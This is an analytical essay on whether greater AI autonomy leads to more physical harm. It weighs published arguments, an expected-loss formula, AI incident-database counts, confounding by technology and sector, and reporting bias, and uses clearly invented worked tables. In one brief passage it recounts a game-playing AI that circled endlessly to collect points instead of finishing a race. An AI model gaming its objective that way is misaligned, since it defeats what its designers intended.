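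Autonomy removes the check that human oversight provides. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strictly, which is nearly true by definition.

Autonomous systems can also do more before anyone notices a problem. Bengio and colleagues consider AI agents riskier because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Mitchell and colleagues add that errors can build on each other over several steps, and that steps that each look safe can be harmful together. A pump that sets its own doses could repeat one error every few minutes, in every hospital that runs the same software. Nurses who approve doses one at a time would slow this down even if they missed the first error.

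An AI system can injure someone only if it can affect a person's body, either through a machine or through someone who follows its advice. A spam filter, for example, can make thousands of unchecked mistakes an hour without hurting anybody.

### What the proponents claim about physical harm

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make the broadest version of the claim, writing that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They reached this conclusion by collecting statements about AI agents from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorting them under 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. They then considered how more autonomy would affect each value. This method can identify ways people might get hurt, but it can't show how often they do.

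They conclude that safety risks rise with autonomy, and mention surgical robots and missile systems as cases where a failed safeguard could kill people. They also list as a benefit that robots can keep people out of danger by defusing bombs, removing poisons and working in dangerous factories. Much of that benefit doesn't depend on autonomy, since a bomb technician who steers a robot from behind a wall is as far from the bomb as one who lets it work alone.

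Mitchell and colleagues oppose only "fully autonomous" agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A robotaxi running fixed software might not meet this definition, even though nobody in the car can take over. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, but say that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on what the people involved do.

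In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) are less concerned with injuries. They associate agency with four characteristics: pursuing a goal without instructions on how to reach it, affecting the world without a human in the loop, acting as if to achieve a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. The second is closest to autonomy. Most of the harms they expect are slow and social, such as rising US rents, which a rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to, or a shift of power towards the people who control the algorithms.

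Chan and colleagues also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work only within a factory and affect only the product. Such a robot can still crush a worker who steps into its path, so a system can injure someone without having agency in this sense. They leave open how closely agency and harm are related, and suggest developing measures of agency so that researchers can study when it causes harm or is correlated with it.

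Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy and "efficacy", a system's power to affect the world, as separate dimensions. Efficacy depends on how much control the system has over its environment, and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one it can affect only through people. They say efficacy helps determine the level of risk, and they want thorough safety measures for systems that act directly on the physical world because such systems can cause material harm.

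They grade four systems on both dimensions, from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, the same as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can use software tools. For efficacy, AlphaGo gets 1 and Claude gets 3, since AlphaGo can only affect a game. Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 for both, which puts it one point above AlphaGo in autonomy and three points above it in efficacy. If self-driving cars injure more people than Go programs do, efficacy is therefore the more likely explanation.

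Autonomy and efficacy overlap, however. A system that recommends treatments to a doctor can affect patients only through that doctor. If the hospital connects the system directly to a drug pump and takes the doctor out of the process, the system becomes more autonomous, and its efficacy rises to the physical category because it can now act on the patient's body directly. Holding efficacy constant in a comparison could therefore hide part of the effect of autonomy.

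### The formal version

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the argument as a formula for the expected loss from a single decision:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

- P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by calculating a wrong dose.
- P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. The rest of this section calls it the propagation probability.
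- E[S|H] is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs. It can be in dollars, deaths or any other unit.

Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by severity, the average loss when harm occurs. If harm can only follow a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the probability that the failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure probability is the same at every level of automation, and they hold severity constant when they calculate the effect of changing automation. In their calculation, automation can therefore affect expected loss only by changing the probability that a failure leads to harm.

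The formula implies that more automation makes harm more likely only if we also assume that the propagation probability rises with automation. That assumption is the informal argument about removing the human check.

The paper's measure of automation, A, makes this premise easier to satisfy. A is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. If nurses approve every dose a pump gives but the hospital takes weeks to discover errors, the pump could get a high score despite having little autonomy. Slow detection is also one reason failures turn into harm, so part of the link between A and the propagation probability is built into the measure.

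#### The credit example

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails in 3% of decisions, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 in fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation. With full automation, 85% of failures take effect. When people review all approvals above $10,000, they catch 85% of failures, so 15% take effect.

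- Full automation: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision.
- Human review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per decision.

Over a month, the lender can expect 25.5 harmful decisions with full automation and 4.5 with review. Review reduces the expected loss by about $1.05 million, so it would be worth having even if it cost $100,000.

Srivastava and Sah call the example "intentionally stylised", and none of its inputs are measurements. The failure rate and severity are the same in both cases, so the loss is 5.67 times as high with full automation only because the propagation probability is 0.85 instead of 0.15. The example shows how much a good check would reduce the loss, but it is not evidence that real checks are that good.

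To estimate the risk of injury, the formula also needs a factor for how often a failure that takes effect injures someone. Srivastava and Sah equate the propagation probability with the probability that a failed output takes effect, which assumes that harm always follows. This may be reasonable for a bad loan, but a car that runs a red light at an empty junction hurts nobody. If the injury factor is the same with and without a human check, adding it lowers both absolute risks but leaves the ratio between them at 5.67.

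### If the autonomous system fails less often

The assumption that automation does not affect the failure rate is plausible when one team builds a model and another decides how to use it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the assumption can be wrong in either direction. An organisation may test a system more carefully if nobody will check its output, but an automated system may also handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases.

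Some forms of autonomy may also cause failures. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game and learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. A system that chooses its own way of reaching a goal can choose one that its designers would have rejected. If this happens more often as people specify less about how to reach the goal, the failure rate rises with autonomy, and the formula underestimates the danger.

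But a company that plans to remove the driver from a car has a strong reason to improve the software first. The table keeps the $50,000 loss from the credit example and varies the failure rate. The first two rows use Srivastava and Sah's inputs, and the other rows use invented ones.

| | Failure rate | Failures that lead to harm | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, human review | 3% | 15% | $225 |
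| Original system, full automation | 3% | 85% | $1,275 |
| Better system, full automation | 1% | 85% | $425 |
| Much better system, full automation | 0.3% | 85% | $127.50 |
| Much better system, human review | 0.3% | 15% | $22.50 |

Without review, a system that fails a third as often as the original still does more harm than the original does with review, while one that fails a tenth as often does less. The harm is equal when the unreviewed system's failure rate is about 0.53%, which is the original's rate divided by 5.67.

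The last two rows show how the rate claim can be false while the causal claim is true. If companies use the much better system without review and the original system with review, the more autonomous system has the lower rate of harm, so the rate claim is false. But removing review from the much better system raises its expected loss from $22.50 to $127.50, so the causal claim is true. Crash statistics that compare robotaxis with cars driven by people are evidence about the rate claim, but they cannot show whether the same robotaxi would crash less with an attentive supervisor.

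The main case study in Srivastava and Sah's paper also shows how much the failure rate matters. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty automated trading software. Srivastava and Sah estimate that human approval of unusual orders and a way to halt trading quickly would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing before installation would have reduced it to $45 million. Both estimates depend on assumed probabilities, and they derived the original failure probability of 98% from this one loss. The case shows how quickly an automated failure can grow, although the damage was financial.

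### If the human check is weak or harmful

The credit example assumes that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Real reviewers may catch far fewer, partly because of what Bengio and colleagues call automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without examining it properly. The 2016 Tesla crash happened even though a driver was supervising the car.

Suppose the loan reviewers caught only 40% of failures. The expected loss with review would then be 0.03 × 0.60 × $50,000 = $900. An automated system with a failure rate of 2% would cost $850 per decision, so failing about a third less often would be enough to do better. Even a weak check reduces harm if everything else stays the same, but a much smaller improvement in the software would make up for losing it.

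A check can also cause harm. A nurse might mistype a correct dose, or a driver might grab the wheel and swerve when the car was steering safely. The formula leaves this out because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a system failure. To include such harm, the formula would need to add the probability that the system gets a decision right and the reviewer then turns it into a harmful one.

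In the credit example, the system gets 97% of decisions right. If reviewers turn 1% of these into errors, each costing the same $50,000, the expected loss with review rises from $225 to $710. At about 2.2%, review does as much harm as it prevents. The threshold is low because correct decisions outnumber failures by about 32 to 1, so reviewers have many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

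Many mistakes by reviewers will be less serious than the failures they are supposed to catch. A nurse who wrongly refuses a dose usually delays treatment, and someone can correct the mistake. The objection is stronger where delay is dangerous. Automatic emergency braking has to act within about a second, so a version that waited for the driver's approval would often brake too late to prevent a crash.

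The formula compares a machine acting alone with the same machine under review. Often, though, the choice is between the machine and a person doing the whole job, and the formula has no term for that person's failures, such as falling asleep at the wheel.

### Severity and the volume of use

Severity may also change with autonomy. Srivastava and Sah say that when an AI agent takes a series of actions, its failures can accumulate before anyone detects them, which makes harm more likely and more severe. For example, a drug pump that gives the wrong dose all night will probably do more damage than one that gives it once.

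Greater severity can reverse the comparison again. In the table, the much better automated system had an expected loss of $127.50, compared with $225 for the original system with review. If the automated system's harmful failures were twice as severe, at $100,000 each, its expected loss would be $255. It would fail a tenth as often as the reviewed system, but its failures would be 5.67 times as likely to lead to harm and the harm would be twice as bad, so its expected loss would be 1.13 times as high.

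The kinds of job organisations automate can also affect severity. Srivastava and Sah ask whether more automated systems tend to operate where the stakes are higher. The opposite is also plausible, since a hospital might let software order bandages by itself but require a signature for morphine. Either pattern would change the average severity in each group of systems without showing what happens when someone removes the check from a particular system.

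The formula gives the loss per decision, but many people who worry about autonomous AI are concerned with the total number of injuries. Chan and colleagues expect systems that are more agentic to do many tasks more cheaply because they need less human labour, which gives companies a reason to use them more. If the lender automated with the much better system and made 10,000 decisions a month instead of 1,000, its expected monthly loss would rise from $225,000 to $1,275,000, even though the expected loss per decision had fallen.

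A higher total is not necessarily a worse outcome, because the injuries robotaxis cause have to be weighed against any they prevent by replacing journeys that people would otherwise have driven themselves. If robotaxis mostly add new journeys, they prevent fewer injuries to offset the ones they cause.

### The prediction for incident data

Srivastava and Sah predict that higher automation will be associated with a higher probability of harm in incident data, once researchers account for sector and severity of harm. They describe the data and methods needed to test this prediction but leave the test to future research.

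Incident databases are poorly suited to measuring the propagation probability, the chance that a failure leads to harm. Measuring it requires counting the failures that did no harm, and failures that people catch rarely enter the record. The records will therefore make failures of supervised systems look far more likely to cause harm than they are, and the benefit of supervision will be hard to see.

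Srivastava and Sah also write that most taxonomies of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database's, have no field for the level of automation. They are mistaken about the AI Incident Database, because both versions of its CSET taxonomy include a field for the level of autonomy. Coders have applied the taxonomy to only some of the incidents, but to enough for a rough comparison of how often physical harm appears at each level of autonomy.

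## What AI incident databases show about autonomy and physical harm

No study found so far gives a complete count of physical harm at each level of autonomy, although several groups of researchers have coded incidents for both. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* has the most useful published figures. Perez mainly studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, but he also coded each system's autonomy and the type of harm. In his data, physical harm is much more common among incidents with agentic systems than among other incidents.

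### How Perez coded the incidents

Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had Claude and Codex each code the other 1,400, based on the database's summary and up to eight news reports per incident. He then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. This may have removed some accidents with several causes, such as crashes in which software played only a small part.

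Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic. He leaves out automatic emergency braking because it only reacts to a momentary condition.

Perez preregistered a prediction that agentic incidents, and especially physically catastrophic ones, would be rare in the database. He concludes that the data support only the prediction about agentic incidents, which made up 120 of the 1,213 incidents (about 10%). Of those 120, 81 (67.5%) involved harm to physical safety.

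### Physical harm in agentic and other incidents

A share of 67.5% means little without the share for less autonomous systems. *The Law of Stop* and its technical supplement don't report how many of the 210 assistive and 883 non-agentic incidents involved physical harm, but they give enough information to work out part of the answer.

In 632 incidents, nobody stopped the system, and nobody could have, because either the technology or the legal authority to do so was missing. Perez counts 64 of these incidents that involved physical harm and 35 that involved agentic systems, with 24 in both groups. The 597 incidents not counted as agentic therefore include 40 that involved physical harm.

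| | Agentic systems | Assistive and non-agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 120 | 1,093 |
| With physical harm | 81 | Not reported (between 40 and 536) |
| Share | 67.5% | Between 4% and 49% |
| Incidents with no available stop | 35 | 597 |
| With physical harm | 24 | 40 |
| Share | 69% | 7% |

Among incidents with no available stop, the share involving physical harm is about ten times as high for agentic systems as for other systems. The 7% for other systems is probably too low to represent all 1,093 of their incidents. Under Perez's rules, harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms counts as a case of missing legal authority, so the 632 incidents behind the 7% include many that involve content that rarely injures anyone. Informational harm accounts for 286 of the 632.

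The missing counts can't reverse the result, though. At least 557 of the 1,093 other incidents involved harm that wasn't physical. Even if all the remaining 536 involved physical harm, the share would be 49%, still well below 67.5%. The true share is likely to be much lower.

Comparing agentic systems with assistive ones is more interesting than comparing them with non-agentic ones, but the published figures include less information about assistive systems. An assistive system leaves the decision to a person, so the comparison comes closer to showing what happens when nobody checks the machine. The non-agentic group includes many tools, such as image generators, that could hardly injure anyone directly.

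The published numbers show that physical harm is more common in agentic incidents than in non-agentic ones, but not that it becomes steadily more common as autonomy rises. Across all 210 assistive incidents, the share involving physical harm could be anywhere from 0% to 89%. Of the 59 assistive incidents with no available stop, at most 36 (61%) can have involved physical harm, compared with 69% for agentic systems. Outside the agentic group, 29 incidents with physical harm lacked a technology to stop the system and 11 lacked the legal authority to stop it. Only 25 assistive incidents lacked a technology, so the maximum is 25 plus 11.

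### What the other physical harms involved

Most agentic incidents involved physical harm, but agentic systems may not account for most physical harms. In the group with no available stop, 40 of the 64 physical harms (63%) came from assistive or non-agentic systems. A low share of these systems' incidents involved physical harm, but they had far more incidents. In the full dataset, agentic systems could account for 13% to 67% of physical harms, depending on the missing counts.

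In 51 of the 64 physical harms, a technical means of stopping the system was missing. Perez also sorted these 51 by kind of system, using the incidents' titles. Chatbots and other conversational systems account for 18, vehicles for 15, robots for 9 and other systems for 9. The conversational cases include users who harmed themselves.

These 51 incidents are only some of the physical harms in the data, so chatbots' one-third share of them may not hold for physical harm overall. They exclude 13 cases in which the missing element was legal authority, and every case in which someone stopped the system or could have. The 2018 Uber death is excluded because Uber suspended its testing programme afterwards, which Perez counts as a stop. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which the database lists as a single incident, are excluded because regulators grounded the aircraft.

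Coders could also disagree about which crashes belong in the group. Perez includes the 2016 Tesla crash on the grounds that no technology then existed to detect the lorry in real time and stop the car. Another coder might say that the driver could have stopped the car with the brake pedal but didn't. Moving crashes like this one out of the group would reduce the share of vehicles in it and increase the share of chatbots.

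Whether agentic systems account for most of the physical harm in these 51 cases depends on whether harm mediated by conversation counts. If it does, agentic systems were involved in 22 of the 51 cases (43%). Excluding the 18 conversational systems leaves 33 cases, of which at least 21 (64%) involved agentic systems.

### Coding errors, near misses and deaths

Perez warns that the two models agreed less on autonomy and type of harm than on his codes for stops, and he reports his finding about autonomy "with particular caution". The gap in physical harm is large enough to remain even with considerable coding error. If 27 of the 81 agentic incidents with physical harm (a third) belonged in another group, the agentic share would fall to 54 of 93, or 58%, and the highest possible share for the other systems would rise only to about 50%.

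Errors that all go in one direction would be harder to rule out. For example, reports of an injury might lead the models to grade a system as more autonomous. Perez checked the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and found that more autonomous systems were still stopped more often. This is only partly reassuring, because he doesn't report the same check for physical harm.

Second, harm to physical safety may include events in which nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, and one entry is about California suspending Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. If a third of the 81 incidents were near misses, the share with an actual injury would be 45%. That is still more than six times the 7% for other systems with no available stop, but it is below the 49% ceiling for all of those systems' incidents, so the missing counts could in principle reverse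 the order.

The tag also gives every physical harm the same weight. The fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as one incident. So does a collision weeks later, when a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who got a scrape and minor bruising. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital, which also counts as one incident.

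Counting deaths instead of incidents could change the comparison completely, because one incident can kill more people than all the others combined. The flight-control software in the Boeing 737 Max reacted to a sensor reading, so under Perez's definition it looks more like emergency braking than like an agent. If coders classed it as non-agentic, a single non-agentic incident would account for all 346 deaths in the two crashes. Agentic systems could therefore have a high share of incidents with physical harm but a low share of deaths.

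### Why it matters that people stop agentic systems more often

Someone stopped the system in 31.7% of the agentic incidents and 17.6% of the non-agentic ones. For assistive systems, the figure is about 23%, calculated from the totals in *The Law of Stop*. The odds of a stop (incidents with a stop divided by incidents without one) are 38 to 82 for agentic systems and about 155 to 728 for non-agentic ones, so the agentic odds are 2.2 times as high. This ratio rises to about 3.1 after Perez controls for the type of harm, which suggests that people stop systems less often when the harm is physical than when an equally autonomous system causes another kind of harm.

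Most stops probably come too late to prevent the first injury. Of the 241 stops in the data, 209 were decisions by companies, infrastructure providers, courts or government agencies, and only 32 were technical cut-offs that acted in real time. Uber, for example, suspended testing after a death, so the suspension could prevent only later crashes.

A suspension like this reduces the number of recorded injuries by keeping the cars off the road, but their injury rate per mile stays the same unless the company also improves them. If people suspend autonomous systems more readily than supervised ones, comparing total injuries makes the autonomous systems look safer than they would with equal use.

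In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The same year, the federal safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla responded with a software update that added more driver monitoring, and the cars stayed on the road. They could therefore still be involved in new incidents, unlike the suspended Cruise taxis.

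Stops can also add incidents to the record. A permit suspension is public and comes with an official statement, so reporters are likely to cover it, and Pony.ai's suspension became its own database entry. Stops could therefore raise or lower the net number of recorded harms. Their effect on the share of recorded incidents that involve harm is just as hard to predict, because a suspension prevents harmless incidents as well as harmful ones.

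The definition of a stop is also not entirely clear. The mall took its security robots out of service within days of the collision with the child, but Perez codes that incident as having no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of testing as a stop, although it also came after the harm was complete. A stricter or looser definition could change the 31.7% figure.

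Perez says the evidence doesn't show whether people stop autonomous systems more often because they are warier of them or because the systems are more dangerous. Only the second explanation would support the claim that autonomy leads to physical harm. Regulators' tools may also explain some of the difference, since a self-driving taxi needs a permit that a state can suspend, while most chatbots need no such permit.

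### What other datasets could show

CSET's coders have graded autonomy and harm for the same incidents, so their data could be used to check Perez's result. The AI Incident Database publishes charts from the newer version of the taxonomy, but they show each field separately, and no published table that combines autonomy with harm has been found.

A researcher could produce one from the full database, but not from the ordinary export on its website, which Perez found leaves out the classification tables. The CSET codes also include a field for whether physical objects were involved, and CSET notes that such incidents are more likely to cause damage or injury. A researcher could use this field to check whether autonomy is still linked to injury after excluding purely digital incidents.

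The numbers would be small, however. The charts list 28 incidents in transport and storage, where one would expect the most crashes, and 21 of them meet CSET's definition of AI harm. That is an average of seven for each of the three levels of autonomy. In health and social work, 7 of 15 incidents meet the definition, and in manufacturing, none of the 3 do. One or two disputed grades could change the result within any of these sectors.

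Allmendinger and colleagues have a much larger dataset of 9,001 incidents. The main results of their paper don't compare physical harm across levels of autonomy, but the researchers have released the coded data, which would make the comparison fairly easy. Their labels also avoid several problems with Perez's:

- They record injury and death as separate types of harm, and coders may include only harm that occurred. Allegations in lawsuits still count.
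- They place each incident in one or two of 47 areas of use, such as health, transport and law enforcement.
- They record what the system did. A chatbot that writes a reply would normally come under "generate" and a car that drives itself under "act".

The last of these would help separate direct from mediated harm. A table of injuries by autonomy alone would group chatbots with robotaxis, because the study's rules classify both as having no human in the loop. A table limited to systems that act would exclude most chatbots, and within transport it could compare cars that drive alone with cars that have a supervising driver.

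Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,129 (68%) come only from the OECD's monitor. A result from this dataset would therefore draw on many events that Perez's study doesn't include, although both depend heavily on news coverage.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose ratings Giudici and colleagues analysed, grades the severity of harm but not the autonomy of the system. Perez and the tracker both rely on the AI Incident Database, so a researcher could match Perez's codes with the tracker's, incident by incident, and check whether agentic systems cause more serious injuries. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary and that patterns in the tracker are only indicative. *The Agent Incident Registry* publishes a table of harm by autonomy, but the table covers harm of any kind, most of which is not physical.

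### From shares to rates and causes

The share of incidents with physical harm can change without any machine becoming safer or more dangerous, because it depends heavily on whether a collection is mostly about malfunctioning machines or also contains thousands of reports on deepfakes and scams. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes an early version of the AI Incident Database that researchers had cleaned by hand, with incidents up to October 2021. Of its 126 incidents, 72 concerned the reliability of the system, and 29 of those 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Among Perez's 632 incidents with no available stop, 10% involved physical harm. The two groups were selected differently, so the drop is not a trend.

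Deepfakes explain only a small part of the difference between agentic and other systems in Perez's data. Many deepfake incidents could create such a difference by lowering the share of incidents that involve physical harm among less autonomous systems. But when all 286 informational harms are removed from the 632 incidents, that share rises only from 7% to about 13% for assistive and non-agentic systems, while the agentic share stays at 69% or rises.

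Testing the claim about rates requires a measure of how much the systems are used, which none of these databases contains. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. But a lower bound on the injuries from each group of systems doesn't show which group injures more people per hour of use.

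In Perez's counts, agentic systems have 81 physical harms, and the other categories have between 40 and 536 each. If the database recorded all physical harms equally well, agentic systems would have a higher rate of harm relative to use than any of the others if people used each of them more than 6.6 times as much. That seems very likely, because people spend far more hours with search engines, social media and chatbots than with self-driving cars and robots.

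But the database almost certainly records car crashes more completely than injuries that follow a chatbot's advice. If it misses enough of these injuries, the less autonomous systems could have the higher rate. The answer depends on how much people use each group of systems and how many injuries go unrecorded, and both are unknown.

Even with a reliable rate for each group, researchers would mostly be comparing different kinds of machine, because vehicles and robots make up most of Perez's agentic group, at least among the cases he sorted by kind. To find out what autonomy adds, they have to compare cars that differ in how autonomous they are.

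## How sector, technology and reporting can produce or hide a link

The type of technology is a likely confounder, because cars and robots can hit people and image generators can't. If coders usually grade cars and robots as autonomous and image generators as tools, autonomy will correlate with injury in an incident database even if driverless cars hit people as often as cars with drivers do.

Most recorded incidents involve systems that can't physically touch anyone. Among incidents coded under the newer CSET taxonomy, the AI Incident Database lists 82 in information and communication, 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation, and 28 in transport and storage. CSET notes that AI used for entertainment is less likely to involve physical objects and so unlikely to cause injury.

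The taxonomy's separate field for physical objects is useful here because a system's sector doesn't show what kind of technology it is. Transport includes both navigation apps and self-driving lorries, and health includes both medical chatbots and surgical robots. A researcher who compares incidents within a single sector would still be comparing systems that only give information with machines that act physically.

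The mix of systems in incident records also changes over time. In an earlier version of its tracker, MIT found that incidents involving systems that generate images, voices or video had risen sharply since 2022, to around half of all reported incidents. Most scales put image generators in the least autonomous group, so growth in these incidents can widen the gap in physical harm between autonomous and other systems even if no machine becomes more dangerous.

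### How a link can reverse

The following numbers are invented. They divide 1,000 incidents into embodied systems, which move or control a physical machine, and software.

| Incidents with physical harm | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied systems | 63 of 90 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Software | 1 of 10 (10%) | 104 of 870 (12%) |
| All systems | 64 of 100 (64%) | 128 of 900 (14%) |

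Overall, the share of incidents with physical harm is more than four times as high for the autonomous systems as for the others. But the autonomous systems have the lower share both among embodied systems and among software. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

It happens because 90% of the high-autonomy incidents involve machines, compared with 3% of the low-autonomy ones. Each overall share is an average of the shares for machines and software, weighted by how many incidents each contributes:

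- High autonomy: 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 10% = 64%
- Low autonomy: 0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 12% = 14%

A researcher can remove the effect of the mix by weighting machine and software incidents the same way in both autonomy groups. Of all 1,000 incidents, 12% involve machines and 88% involve software. With those weights, the share of incidents with physical harm is 17% for high autonomy (0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 10%) and 20% for low autonomy (0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 12%). This replaces the large gap with a small one in the opposite direction.

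Confounding can also hide a link. Suppose we swap the two column headings, so that people supervise most of the machines while most of the software acts without review. Within each type of technology, the more autonomous systems have the higher share of physical harm: 80% compared with 70% for machines, and 12% compared with 10% for software. But overall, the share is 14% for the more autonomous systems and 64% for the less autonomous ones, so autonomy appears to make AI safer.

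Differences between sectors could plausibly hide a link between autonomy and physical harm, because a car that can crash may be coded as less autonomous than a chatbot. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 41 incidents with Tesla crashes among 962 in the AI Incident Database, and a driver has to supervise Tesla's Autopilot throughout. Under the coding rules that Allmendinger and colleagues used, a chatbot's unreviewed reply counts as human out of the loop.

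### Where adjustment runs out

No published study found so far compares physical harm across levels of autonomy while controlling for both sector and technology. Such a comparison would be hard to do well even with access to all the coded incidents.

One obstacle is that some groups contain few incidents. In the invented table, only 10 incidents involve highly autonomous software, and one of them is physical. If a coder classified a second one as physical, the physical share in that group would be 20%, and the adjusted share for high autonomy would rise from 17% to 26%, above the 20% for low autonomy. One disputed incident out of 1,000 would therefore reverse the result. This is because software makes up 88% of all incidents, so the adjustment gives those ten cases 88% of the weight in the high-autonomy share.

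*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a similar problem, with too few incidents involving approval-gated systems for a precise adjusted estimate. Dividing incidents by sector as well makes the groups even smaller.

The definition of autonomy can leave some groups empty no matter how many incidents researchers collect. For example, the agentic category in *The Law of Stop* includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots but excludes most software that writes text. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes many kinds of generative systems, but it includes physical machines without generative AI only if they are autonomous.

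If coders graded every machine as autonomous and all software as non-autonomous, the data would contain no supervised machine to compare with an autonomous one. No statistical method could separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of having a body. A regression might still produce an estimate, but the estimate would depend on assumptions about machines missing from the data.

Perez's categories are less extreme, because they include some software agents among the agentic systems and put automatic emergency braking in a lower group. But comparing emergency brakes with self-driving cars isn't a good test of autonomy either. Emergency brakes act only when the car detects an imminent collision, so an incident with them is likely to involve a crash or something close to one, whereas a self-driving car can get into the database by blocking a street.

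Broad categories can also distort the comparison. "Embodied" covers both a security robot moving at walking pace and a car on a motorway. If most of the autonomous machines were slow robots and most of the supervised ones were fast cars, autonomy would appear to reduce harm even after a researcher controlled for embodiment.

### Whether to control for sector at all

Some might object that controlling for sector hides part of the harm autonomy causes, because autonomy can make a risky use possible.

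Suppose a company's delivery robot needs an operator to walk beside it. Operators are expensive, so the company uses the robot only in warehouses, where it injures one person per million hours. The company then develops a version that works alone, which is just as safe in warehouses, and uses it on pavements for half of its hours. It injures five people per million hours there, so its overall rate is three per million hours.

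A researcher who compares the two versions only in warehouses would find that autonomy makes no difference, and no comparison is possible on pavements because there are no supervised robots there. But the injury rate has tripled because the robot no longer needs an operator. In this example, the setting is a mediator, meaning a step between autonomy and injury. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

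The objection is correct about that robot, but it doesn't apply to every decision about autonomy. A hospital deciding whether to let a drug pump change doses without a nurse's approval will use the pump on the same ward either way, so it should control for the setting. A city deciding whether to allow unsupervised robots on its pavements needs the total effect, including the injuries that happen only because the robots can now go there.

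The objection also doesn't justify a comparison that ignores technology. Autonomy let the delivery robot onto the pavement, but the robot already had wheels and a motor. An image generator stays software even when people stop checking its output. The gap between 64% and 14% in the invented table comes from comparing machines with software, so it doesn't measure the total effect of autonomy on either.

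A better estimate of autonomy's total effect would hold constant whatever the company had decided before it chose the level of autonomy, such as the robot's weight and top speed. It would count injuries wherever the company used the robot. The estimate could also show a reduction in harm, for instance if machines that need no operator replaced people in a mine.

Researchers should control for technology by default, because most systems in incident databases remain the same kind of technology as they become more autonomous, as cars do. An exception is software that gains direct control of physical equipment along with autonomy, as when a hospital connects a dosing system directly to a pump. For sector, researchers could reasonably publish the comparison both with and without the control, and say which decision each version is meant to inform.

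### How reporting changes the share

Even a comparison between two otherwise identical machines can go wrong if journalists report their incidents at different rates. In another invented example, two systems each have 1,000 incidents, and each injures someone in 100 of them. Journalists report 90% of each system's injuries. But because the autonomous system is a novelty, they report half of its harmless incidents, compared with 5% of the other system's.

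| | Autonomous system | Other system |
|---|---|---|
| Events with an injury | 100 | 100 |
| Reported injuries | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless events | 900 | 900 |
| Reported harmless events | 450 | 45 |
| Injury share in the record | 90 of 540 (17%) | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| True injury share | 10% | 10% |

The other system appears four times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Both recorded shares are also too high, because people are more likely to report injuries than harmless events.

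The size of the distortion follows from a simple formula for the odds of injury (events with an injury divided by events without one).

Recorded odds = true odds × (chance that an injury is reported ÷ chance that a harmless event is reported)

The true odds are 1 to 9 for both systems. The autonomous system's chances of reporting are 0.9 and 0.5, so its recorded odds are 1 to 5. The other system's chances are 0.9 and 0.05, so its recorded odds are 2 to 1.

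Reporting affects the injury share only through the ratio between the chance that an injury is reported and the chance that a harmless event is reported. If journalists covered all events with robots, both injuries and harmless events, twice as often as similar events with other machines, the injury share for robots would stay the same. The count of reported robot injuries would double, and so would any injury rate calculated from it. The share changes when journalists cover harmless events with robots but ignore harmless events with other machines.

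The formula also shows roughly how strong the bias would have to be to explain a real result. In *The Law of Stop*, among incidents with no available stop, 69% of those with agentic systems and 7% of the others involved physical harm. For reporting alone to produce that gap, the ratio would have to be about 30 times as high for agentic systems as for the rest. This seems unlikely, especially as interest in harmless robot incidents would tend to narrow the gap, but no one has measured the ratio for either group.

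Controlling for technology doesn't remove the effect of different reporting rules. Two operators of the same car model can have different recorded injury shares if only one has to report every dent.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examines 145 of these collisions, which happened in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022 and involved cars with a human supervisor. About 16% resulted in reported injuries. The figure is low partly because the cars mostly drove on local roads at low speeds, and partly because companies must report even minor collisions that no newspaper would mention. Comparing this 16% with the injury share in news stories about other cars would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

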